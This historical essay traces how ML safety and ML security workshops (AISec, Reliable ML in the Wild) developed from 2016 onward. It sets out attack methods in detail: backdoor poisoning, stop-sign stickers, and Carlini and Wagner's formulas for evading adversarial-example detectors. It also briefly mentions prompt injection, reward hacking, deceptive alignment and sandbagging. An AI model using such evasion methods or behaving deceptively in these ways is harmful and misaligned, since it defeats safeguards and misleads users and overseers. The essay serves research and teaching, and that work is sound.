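# Machine Learning Safety and Machine Learning Security as Separate Workshop Communities, 2016 to 2022

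## What safety and security meant to machine learning researchers in 2016

Machine learning builds software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. These models fail in many ways, and between 2016 and 2022 two groups of researchers met to discuss the failures, mostly at different conferences. One group met at the main machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which changed its abbreviation from NIPS to NeurIPS in 2018. This group used words such as "reliable", "safe" and "aligned" to describe its subject. The other group spoke of "security" and "privacy" and met at computer security conferences, mainly the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the IEEE Symposium on Security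 and Privacy.

Much of the discussion took place in workshops, which are one-day meetings held alongside a larger conference. Volunteers organise each workshop, set its topic, describe the papers they want in a public call for papers, and choose which to accept. A handful of people can start a workshop within a year, so new subjects often appear there before they are established in the main conference.

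### How a workshop comes about

NIPS (2016) invited researchers who wanted to chair a workshop at its December 2016 meeting in Barcelona to submit proposals by mid-July. The conference wanted workshops to be an "informal forum" for open problems and controversial issues. It recommended no more than twelve talks a day and favoured proposals that left time for discussion. The volunteers were responsible for each workshop's programme, publicity and moderation. At ICML (2017), the workshop chairs and conference organisers judged the proposals.

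By 2022 competition among NeurIPS workshop proposals was stiff enough that the workshop chairs published detailed advice. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked for up to three pages on the topic and speakers and two on the organisers, plus enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews. The chairs accepted 63 of 106 proposals and reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (2022) that they had also tried to balance research areas. They left the choice of papers to each workshop's organisers and the reviewers those organisers recruited.

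CCS had stricter rules for workshops than NIPS. Its steering committee reviewed the proposals, and every topic had to fall within computer and communications security (ACM CCS, 2017). A workshop on learning systems that fail without an attacker would have been hard to fit within that scope. NIPS required only that a topic be relevant to "an appreciable fraction" of its community, which allowed for workshops on either safety or security.

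CCS also gave each workshop archival proceedings, a permanent volume published in the ACM's online library. ACM CCS's *CCS'16 Call for Workshops* (2016) contains the same rule. Authors usually cannot publish a paper elsewhere after it appears in proceedings. NIPS's *Call for Papers* (2016) ruled out work that had already appeared in another publication, but allowed papers that their authors had posted on arXiv, a public server for research papers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2022) also explicitly allowed work from non-archival workshops, such as those at NeurIPS and ICML. A machine learning researcher could therefore show a promising, half-finished result at a NeurIPS workshop and still submit it to the main conference, whereas publishing it as a full paper at a security workshop would have ruled out that submission.

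A machine learning researcher lost little if a workshop had no proceedings, because the paper was probably already online. Sutton and Gong (2017) checked which papers from 63 selective computer science conferences were on arXiv. More than 60% of published machine learning papers were there, compared with 23% across all the conferences in 2017. At ICML that year, authors had posted 48% of the accepted papers before reviewing ended.

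The evidence on security is more limited. Sutton and Gong counted at least ten arXiv papers from 2017 at no security conference, but about a third of the conferences had not yet released that year's data, and the study excluded the separate archive that cryptographers use. Aalto University's *Leading publication venues for security and privacy research* is a better sign that security workshops counted as real publication venues, because it includes AISec, the workshop on artificial intelligence and security at CCS, and links to its proceedings.

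Security organisers made room for researchers who wanted to present work without committing it to the proceedings. AISec's *Call for Papers* (2017) invited presentation-only papers alongside those the ACM would publish, as well as five-minute talks on work in progress. According to IEEE's page for the event, the 2018 Deep Learning and Security Workshop offered a choice between a six-page paper in the proceedings and a four-page extended abstract outside them. Researchers who chose the abstract could still submit a longer version elsewhere.

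### Safety as the prevention of accidents

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, presented safety as a subject that machine learning researchers could immediately study through experiments. The paper was about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. In an accident, the designer has a task in mind, perhaps never written down exactly, and the system does something harmful that nobody expected. The paper described five problems, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as the example.

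Two of the problems come from a wrong objective function, the formula a system is trained to maximise. Negative side effects are damage to things the formula leaves out. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning.

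The problem of scalable oversight arises when people can evaluate a system's objective, but each evaluation takes too much effort to do often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw out sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking the office staff whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask them about every object.

The remaining problems can arise even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without trials that do serious harm, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift concerns how a model behaves when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on the new data and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

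"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews one method that assumes the mix of inputs changes between the old setting (p₀) and the new one (p\*), while the relation between input and correct answer stays fixed, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). An engineer can then weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x) and estimate from old data how the model will do on new data. The estimate becomes very unstable when the two distributions are far apart, because a few examples carry very large weights. Engineers also cannot test the assumption without correct answers from the new setting, so the method may fail without anyone noticing.

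Security falls just outside this definition of an accident. Amodei and colleagues said in their introduction that they strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but focused on "another class of problem". A list near the end, headed "Related Problems in Safety", describes security in a single question: "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" A footnote distinguishes security problems, such as a criminal fooling a legitimate face recognition system, from abuse, such as a criminal training a system to break into websites. Amodei and colleagues expected these related topics to intersect fruitfully with their own.

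The body of the paper separates safety from security less clearly. Security researchers were already studying adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get them wrong. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a reward function may itself be a neural network with the same weakness, and they called adversarial examples "just one manifestation of reward hacking". In that case no outsider needs to tamper with anything, because training pushes the system towards whatever the reward network overrates, which is much what an attacker would look for. Their suggested remedies included using a sandbox, a technique borrowed from computer security, to isolate the system from its reward signal.

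"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept more distance from an older discussion about machines far more capable than people. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on this subject, but Amodei and colleagues considered that work more philosophical and not much applied to modern machine learning. A central idea in the older discussion was value alignment, which means making a system pursue what its users or society want rather than a faulty stand-in for it. Much of the worry concerned existential risk, or x-risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which they said tended to lead to imprecise speculation.

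### Security as defence against an attacker

The security tradition starts from an attacker with a goal. Ten years before *Concrete Problems*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) examined how someone could make a machine learning system malfunction in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their example was an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. Work of this kind depends on a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want. Following standard security practice, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

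Machine learning security researchers classified attacks by influence, specificity and the kind of security violation. Influence is whether the attack alters training. A causative attack does so through the data, while an exploratory attack probes the learner, or analyses it offline, to discover what it will let through. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen point, to attacks in which any error will do. An integrity attack gets intrusions past the detector, while an availability attack produces so many errors that the system becomes useless and its administrator may have to switch it off. For example, corrupting the training data so that the detector ignores one particular exploit is a targeted, causative integrity attack.

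Data poisoning is a causative attack that tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies an older type of classifier, introduces it using the causative and exploratory categories. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Planting one through the training data is also a causative attack.

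Adversarial examples belong with the attacks on a finished model. Let f be the model, x an input and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change to any one pixel. The number ε limits how large a change the attacker can make, and if it is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model should give. High average accuracy offers little protection, since the attacker can pick the worst change within that limit.

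*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, grew out of a talk at AISec in 2010 and defined its field by the presence of an adversarial opponent. *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, likewise reserved the term "secure learning" for algorithms that perform well under adversarial conditions. Amodei and colleagues cited the second paper beside their question about malicious adversaries, so they knew the tradition they were setting aside.

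The two traditions nevertheless share a starting point. Barreno and colleagues described ordinary learning as choosing a function f that minimises the total loss on the training set, Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how bad each error is. Researchers often justify this approach by assuming that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. This assumption fails when an attacker deliberately breaks it, and it can also fail when the weather changes.

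*Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2016) groups "disasters" and "adversaries" together as large changes that the standard theory fails to address. It is a set of slides for a workshop of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The slides are dated January 2016 but cite conference papers from later that year, so January 2017 is more likely. Their example is a model that errs on 1% of inputs. That may be tolerable if inputs arrive at random, but an adversary trying to minimise the model's performance, or an agent maximising its own score, could steer towards that 1%.

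### One stop sign, three explanations

Suppose snow covers part of a stop sign, and a self-driving car trained only on pictures from a dry climate reads it as a speed limit sign and drives on. Amodei and colleagues would call this an accident, because nobody meant any harm and the designers had not prepared the system for a setting unlike its training data. They would look for more varied data and for a model that detects its own uncertainty and slows the car. The 2006 taxonomy does not cover the event, because there is no attacker to classify.

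Now suppose the weather is clear and someone has put a sticker on the sign to fool the car. This is a targeted, exploratory attack on the integrity of the system. A year after *Concrete Problems*, researchers tried a very similar attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), that label was a speed limit sign.

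*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon followed as a reply. A detector has to find the sign within a whole scene, whereas a classifier only labels a picture of it, so fooling one classifier did not show that a complete driving system would fail. Stickers also fit the formula above rather loosely. They change a few pixels a great deal, so a limit on the altered area describes them better than a limit on the change to each pixel. If the attacker had instead added mislabelled pictures of stickered signs to the training set, the attack would have been causative, with the sticker as a backdoor trigger.

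A car might also misread a clean stop sign because its designers rewarded it only for speed. If the part of the system that reads signs learns from that reward, training will push it towards misreading stop signs, because reading them correctly slows the car down. Training on more pictures of snowy or stickered signs would not help. Amodei and colleagues would count this as an accident too, since a wrong objective is a form of poor design. For someone working on value alignment, it is the central case.

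The three examples differ exactly in how they involve the loss function ℓ. In the snow example, the designers minimised the average loss under p₀, but the car then drove in conditions distributed as p\*. In the sticker example, the relevant loss is the maximum of ℓ(f(x + d), y) over every change d that the attacker can make, instead of the average. In the speed reward example, ℓ itself is wrong, and a car could minimise it perfectly while running every stop sign.

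### The workshops, 2016 to 2022

Researchers discussed these failures at the workshops below. The website of TSRML, a NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy machine learning, lists several of the security workshops under *Related Workshops* (2022).

| Year | Host conference | Title |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2022 | ACM CCS | Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) |
| 2016 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
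| 2016 | NIPS | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 2017 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 2017 | NIPS | Machine Learning and Computer Security |
| 2017 | NIPS | Aligned Artificial Intelligence |
| 2018–2022 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Deep Learning and Security Workshop |
| 2019 | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance |
| 2019 | ICML | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning |
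| 2020 | ICLR | Towards Trustworthy ML: Rethinking Security and Privacy for ML |
| 2021 | ICLR | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | Workshop on Machine Learning Safety |

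## AISec: the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security at ACM CCS

AISec has met every year alongside CCS since 2008 and was in its ninth year when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016. The chairs of AISec (2016) described the workshop's role as merging practical security problems with advances in AI and machine learning, and called it the premier meeting place for researchers interested in both.

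In a summary of the *Proceedings of the 2016 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security Workshop* (2016), the organisers wrote of security and machine learning researchers that "neither community devotes much attention to the other". Security researchers usually treated a learning algorithm as a black box that solves a problem. The call for papers for AISec (2016) contains the same complaint, as does a summary of the *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2017), which adds that machine learning researchers seldom considered security or privacy when designing their algorithms. The 2017 summary calls work between the two fields "secure learning" and describes AISec as its primary venue.

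AISec's organisers wanted to close the gap between security and machine learning. They took no position on safety, and in 2016 machine learning conferences were only beginning to hold safety workshops.

### What the 2017 call covered

AISec (2017) lists 26 topics under three headings. The six "theoretical topics related to security" include adversarial learning, the economics of security, robust statistics (methods that still give sound estimates when some of the data are bad) and differential privacy (adding noise so that no single person's record noticeably changes a result). The ten "security applications" are uses of learning, such as catching spam, phishing, malware and network intrusions. The ten "security-related AI problems" include designing CAPTCHAs, finding software bugs by intelligent probing, privacy-preserving data mining and methods for generating training and test sets.

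None of the 26 topics is about a system that does harm by itself, and none covers accidents, wrong objectives or value alignment. Robust statistics and the detection of anomalous behaviour are the closest, since both might help a car deal with a snow-covered stop sign, but the organisers' examples of anomaly detection were fraud prevention and authentication. They said their list was not exhaustive, so someone could have submitted a paper on reward hacking, but would have had to explain how it related to security.

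Safety would have fitted more easily into the call three years earlier. The call in AISec's *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014) opens with AI in electrical grids, road networks and healthcare, where an accident is as easy to imagine as an attack, but the organisers used these examples to introduce "security and privacy problems". The 2017 call no longer has this passage.

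The organisers put spam filters on the same list as attacks on learning because a spam filter always has opponents. Spammers can see which messages get through and change the next batch accordingly, so anyone who builds a filter with machine learning soon has to study how people evade it. The same is true of detectors for malware, phishing and fraud. The 2017 call makes this connection when it describes security-sensitive uses of learning as new territory, "in which adversaries may attempt to mislead or evade intelligent machines".

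Two papers from AISec 2016 show how close machine learning safety and security are as subjects. *Prescience* is about when to retrain a malware detector, which goes out of date as malware changes. This is distribution shift, except that an opponent causes much of it. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* deals with opponents who modify malicious samples so that a trained detector classifies them as harmless.

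Many of the people running AISec faced opponents like these in their jobs, which probably helped keep applications prominent. Eleven of the 29 members of the 2017 programme committee came from companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Craigslist, and two of the four organisers were at LinkedIn and Google.

### The security side's own history

Battista Biggio, one of the 2017 organisers, and Fabio Roli, a member of that year's committee, also wrote a history of the field, *Wild Patterns: Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2017). They argued that researchers had studied attacks on simpler models well before deep learning researchers took up the subject. Many deep learning researchers date adversarial examples to *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli cite earlier work, including a paper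 from AISec 2011 on the risks of learning in adversarial environments.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) cite security work on linear classifiers from 2004 and 2005, followed by broader studies by Barreno and colleagues from 2006 and 2010. For attacks on trained neural networks, they credit a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues and the paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

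However, much of this early work did not appear at security conferences. The 2004 and 2005 papers appeared at a data mining conference, the 2010 study in the journal *Machine Learning*, and the 2013 paper at a European machine learning conference. Machine learning researchers who missed the security literature therefore missed some papers published in their own field's venues. The complaint that the two communities ignored each other describes what people read more accurately than where they published.

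### The 2016 and 2022 programmes

AISec 2016 received 38 submissions, a record at the time, and its chairs accepted 12 (32%). They grouped the papers into four themes: security data sets, machine learning and security in practice, foundations, and privacy. According to dblp's *9th AISec@CCS 2016* (2016), a page in a computer science bibliography, the session on data sets had only one paper, which presented 10 billion records collected from 30 people's smartphones.

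Most of the 12 papers used learning to solve a security problem or dealt with privacy. Several looked for malware in network traffic, and two examined whether someone could identify people in a social network after its owner had removed their names. Only *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* was mainly about protecting a classifier from an attacker. *DeepDGA* came close, using learning both to detect the web addresses that malware generates to contact its controllers and to generate such addresses itself. Elie Bursztein of Google gave the keynote, on why machine learning is hard to apply to online abuse.

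A few years later, more of the workshop covered attacks on machine learning. dblp's *14th AISec@CCS 2021* (2021) shows that Carlini co-edited the 2021 proceedings and that they open with a session on adversarial machine learning. ACM CCS's *AISec'22* (2022) lists 14 papers in the 2022 proceedings: five on privacy, five on adversarial machine learning and four on machine learning for cybersecurity.

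Three of the five privacy papers in 2022 were about membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The other two were about federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. One of the adversarial papers, *Just Rotate It*, planted a backdoor by rotating a few objects in the training pictures and labelling them wrongly. In the stop sign example, an attacker using this method could turn the sign instead of putting a sticker on it. The paper tested five defences against backdoors and found that none worked consistently.

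The cybersecurity papers were close to everyday practice. Millar and colleagues, for example, trained a model to separate real weaknesses in web applications from false alarms. It produced 20% fewer false positives and 40% fewer false negatives than a simpler model on 91,324 findings from 19 organisations.

A paper by Applebaum and colleagues came closest to the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They trained software agents by trial and error to defend a computer network and found that no method was best in every scenario. How well an agent performed on networks it had not seen depended partly on how the researchers had encoded the state of the network. Safety researchers would call this robustness to distributional shift, but AISec listed the paper under "Machine Learning for Cybersecurity", in a programme with no session on safety.

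### How Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors

The 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, both then at Berkeley, is a good example of how security researchers judge a defence. After most attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, some researchers turned to detecting altered images and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner collected ten such detectors from seven recent papers and tried to get past each one.

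They used two standard collections of small images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. CIFAR-10 is considerably harder, and their networks reached 91.5% accuracy on it, compared with 99.4% on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge, following the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the detector or its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters, and can design an attack around them.

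The basic attack starts from an image x and looks for the nearest image x′ that the network assigns to a wrong class t of the attacker's choice. It does so by solving

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score the network gives class i before converting the scores to probabilities. The loss ℓ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class. It becomes negative once the target's score is the highest, and stops falling when the margin reaches κ, so a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The number c balances the two aims. The image barely changes and keeps its correct label if c is too small, but no longer looks much like the original if c is too large.

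A perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together. For several detectors, Carlini and Wagner did this by treating the pair as a single network with one extra class, "adversarial". With N ordinary classes, and with D(x) as a detector score that is positive when the detector raises an alarm, they defined

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ, where n = N.

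The extra class gets the highest score when D(x) is positive, and one of the ordinary classes does when D(x) is negative. The attacker can then run the basic attack on G, and any image that G puts in the target class has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

The table gives the main results. The sizes are average distances between the original and the altered image, without the defence and then with it. Several detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which re-describes data along the directions in which they vary most.

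| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant 40% false alarms | Always succeeded; 2.05 to 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate network that examines the image | Caught 98% on MNIST; same weakness on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded; 2.05 to 2.31 on MNIST |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% with 28% false alarms on CIFAR-10 | Evaded; 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
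| PCA on the image | Worked on MNIST; no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only the main components |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary, undefended image network |
| PCA on the inner layers | Caught 62% with 37% false alarms on MNIST, 56% with 40% on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Missed the attack, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | – |
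| Density estimate from the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST; failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded; 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST |
| Random changes to the network (dropout) | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No larger change needed |

Some detectors had seemed effective only because earlier researchers had tested them on weak attacks. The network that examined inner layers caught 99% of adversarial examples made by two simpler methods, but did much worse on the stronger attack, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it.

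PCA on the image, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed, failed for a different reason. Adversarial MNIST digits differed from natural ones in the last principal components, but Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels. The makers of MNIST had centred each digit in a larger frame, so those pixels were almost always zero, and an attack usually changes them slightly. The detector relied on this artefact, which CIFAR-10 lacks. The density estimate also did badly on CIFAR-10, where it rated the adversarial image as more natural than the original 80% of the time.

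The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It switches parts of the network off at random, runs the same image many times and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like G, but the detector still caught 60% of their images because its uncertainty score varied too widely for any value of c to work. They then abandoned the combined function, took many copies of the network with different parts switched off, and looked for an image that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but were still invisible. They considered dropout the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

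Hiding the details of a detector did not help much either. To imitate a limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one model on each half, and designed their attack using only one of the models. Against the detector with an extra "adversarial" class, 98% of the images also fooled the other model. The average change to an image was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no defence. Even with dropout, 90% of the MNIST images also fooled the other model.

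### The rule for testing a defence

Carlini and Wagner concluded from these results that anyone proposing a defence must show that it holds against an attacker who knows about it and is trying to get around it. They also asked researchers to use the strongest known attacks, test on more than MNIST, report false alarms as well as successes, and release their code. Because a detector with "60% accuracy" could be very useful or worthless, they wanted papers to report at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of natural images set off an alarm. They had been unable to get code for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking for it.

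The missing code slightly weakens their results because they had to rebuild those detectors. They found the one that examined inner layers very hard to train, so its original designers might have made it work better. They also tested PCA on inner layers only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although its designers had used the larger ImageNet collection. I doubt that the detectors would have resisted the attacks even without these limitations, since the same attack methods worked on so many different designs.

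A more serious problem is that the rule depends on the tester's skill. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attack on dropout, they would have reported a fairly successful defence. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker chose a poor loss function, and the rule gives no sure way to tell which.

The rule also distinguishes security from the kind of safety work Amodei and colleagues described. A detector that catches 95% of strange inputs could prevent many accidents for a car in the snow, but an attacker would choose inputs from the other 5%, as in the example from Liang and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner wrote that higher benchmark accuracy is useful in ordinary machine learning but not enough for secure machine learning.

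Other researchers soon took up the method. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) also tested a new detector against attackers who knew about the defence and attackers who did not. It concluded that the detector outperformed existing ones against attackers who did not know, which is the easier case for a defender. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), repeated most of the advice but garbled part of it. It warned that "simply focusing on white-box attacks is risky", using the usual term for attacks with full knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's main worry was that researchers were leaving such attacks out.

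### Safety enters the call

For several years after 2017, AISec's organisers adapted to deep learning but kept the same basic subject. Nicolas Papernot's keynote at the 2018 workshop, which appears in ACM SIGSAC's *AISec Proceedings* (2018), covered possible attacks on machine learning and what Saltzer and Schroeder's long-established principles for designing secure systems could contribute. Help Net Security's *ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISEC) 2019* (2019), a notice for the following year's meeting, adds a sentence about the spread of deep learning, "whose security properties are difficult to reason about directly".

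The programme of the *16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2023) has 21 papers. One, *Task-Agnostic Safety for Reinforcement Learning*, has "safety" in its title, and the organisers put it in the machine learning security session. The best paper award went to work on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page.

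The call for papers in AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) lists "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI" last among 13 "security-related AI problems", just below an entry on misuse such as automated hacking and deepfakes. The safety entry was absent in 2017. Its wording suggests that the organisers added it in 2023 or 2024, after ChatGPT had made generative AI a common subject. The addition had little visible effect on the 2024 programme, whose 18 papers fell under machine learning security, privacy and system security.

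The organisers kept the line in the *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) and added "Securing AI agents" elsewhere on the list. Most of that year's 24 papers were about attacks, privacy or "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). A few would also have interested safety researchers. *LLM-CVX* measured how well language models could exploit known software weaknesses, and *JailbreaksOverTime* studied how to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards as those attempts changed.

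In 2026 the organisers went much further. The call in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) has a fourth heading, "AI Safety and Trustworthiness", with ten topics, including four that don't require an outside attacker: specification gaming, another name for reward hacking; scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues had listed among their five problems ten years earlier; deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal; and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

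After adding the new heading, the organisers still placed the workshop as a whole at the intersection of security and privacy with AI. They divided the November 2026 programme into "AI for Security and Privacy", with 15 posters, and "Security and Privacy of AI", with 24. Safety had no session of its own, so the division does not show how many of the 39 papers belonged under the new heading. The four papers that won or were runners-up for awards suggest that security was still the main interest. One was about using prompt injection to defend against AI hackers, another was about data leaks from tools that test or guard language models, and a third was about attacks on the memory of AI agents. The fourth, *ScopeBench*, was closer to safety and examined whether AI agents stay within the agreed limits of a security job when under pressure to reach a goal.

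The 2026 keynotes also approached safety from the security side. Alexandra Dmitrienko of the University of Duisburg-Essen spoke about how an attacker can disable the parts of a language model that keep it from harmful behaviour, and how to make those parts less fragile. Boris Köpf of Microsoft proposed labelling data by how secret and trustworthy they are, and enforcing fixed rules about where an AI agent may send them. He wanted to stop agents from obeying hidden instructions, which is a security problem, and from oversharing private information, which can happen without an attacker.

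## Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, 2016 and 2017

In 2016, AISec's organisers were complaining that security and machine learning researchers ignored each other. The same year, a group of machine learning researchers started Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop on failures with and without an attacker. It met at ICML in New York in June 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona in December 2016 and at ICML in Sydney in August 2017. "In the wild" means in ordinary use, where conditions may differ from those in training and testing.

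Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge helped organise all three meetings. Percy Liang of Stanford joined them for the first two, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley for the last two. The other organisers in New York were Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. David Duvenaud of Toronto helped organise the Barcelona meeting, and Smitha Milli of Berkeley helped organise the one in Sydney. None of the nine organisers worked mainly in computer security.

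### The three calls for papers

Steinhardt posted the first call for papers, *CfP* (2016), in April 2016, two months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. It opens with the question of how anyone can be confident that a system will keep working when its inputs are new or come from an adversary. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), for the Barcelona meeting, and Weller's *CfP* (2017), for Sydney, reuse much of the text but cover more topics. All three use self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as their examples.

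| | ICML, June 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 | ICML, August 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial inputs | Withstanding new or adversarial inputs; spotting bad ones and acting cautiously | The same, plus corrupted training data | As at NIPS, plus people who are themselves adversarial |
| Distribution shift | Large changes, such as no overlap between training and test data | Large changes, such as low overlap; noticing when to retrain | As at NIPS |
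| Monitoring | Letting people judge a large system for themselves and intervene | Judging large systems, including where human monitoring is infeasible | Judging large systems; tools for when things go wrong |
| Objectives | Acting while uncertain about the loss function | Learning a value function that reflects users' values | As at NIPS, plus reward hacking |
| Fields invited | None named | Human-robot interaction, security, causal inference, multi-agent systems | Reinforcement learning, human-robot interaction, game theory, cognitive science, security |

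The organisers hardly changed their main question about adversaries, which was how to make a system robust to "novel or potentially adversarial inputs". They also asked what to do when the training data depend on the system's own behaviour or on other agents. From Barcelona onwards their example was users who respond to changes in a system and may act strategically, which was also a problem for the spam filters discussed at AISec.

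In the first call, for the New York meeting, the organisers asked about distribution shift with "zero" overlap between the old and new data. They changed "zero" to "low" for the later meetings, which made the problem easier. The weighting method in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is unstable when the old and new data overlap only slightly, and it cannot work when they do not overlap at all, because there are no relevant old examples to weight.

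Their interest in objectives grew the most. In New York, they wrote half a sentence about how an agent should act in an unfamiliar setting when it is uncertain about its loss function. By Sydney, they listed value alignment and reward hacking as separate topics and linked to an OpenAI blog post about a boat in a racing game that scores points by going in circles instead of finishing the race.

### Robustness, awareness and adaptation

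In the abstract for the Sydney meeting of ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers divided reliability into robustness, awareness and adaptation. A robust system performs well despite problems with its data or model. An aware system can tell when conditions have changed or when its confidence is misplaced, and an adaptive one adjusts to new situations or objectives. For example, a robust car would read a snow-covered stop sign correctly. An aware car might fail to read the sign but would recognise the failure and slow down, and an adaptive car would learn over the winter what snowy signs look like.

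The organisers mentioned attackers only under robustness, where they listed four things a system should withstand: adversaries, distributional shift, model misspecification and corrupted data. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters could represent the true relation between inputs and answers, as when an engineer fits a straight line to a curve. Misspecification and shift can occur without an attacker, and corrupted data may come from a broken sensor or careless labelling as well as from poisoning. The organisers therefore treated adversaries as one source of trouble among several.

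The three headings do not cover the problem of a wrong objective very well. A car rewarded only for speed could be robust, aware and adaptive and still run stop signs. Being able to adapt to a new objective, such as a different destination chosen by the owner, does not help if the designers gave the car the wrong goal to begin with. The organisers included value alignment and reward hacking in the full call's longer list of questions, along with monitoring and a topic called "human factors".

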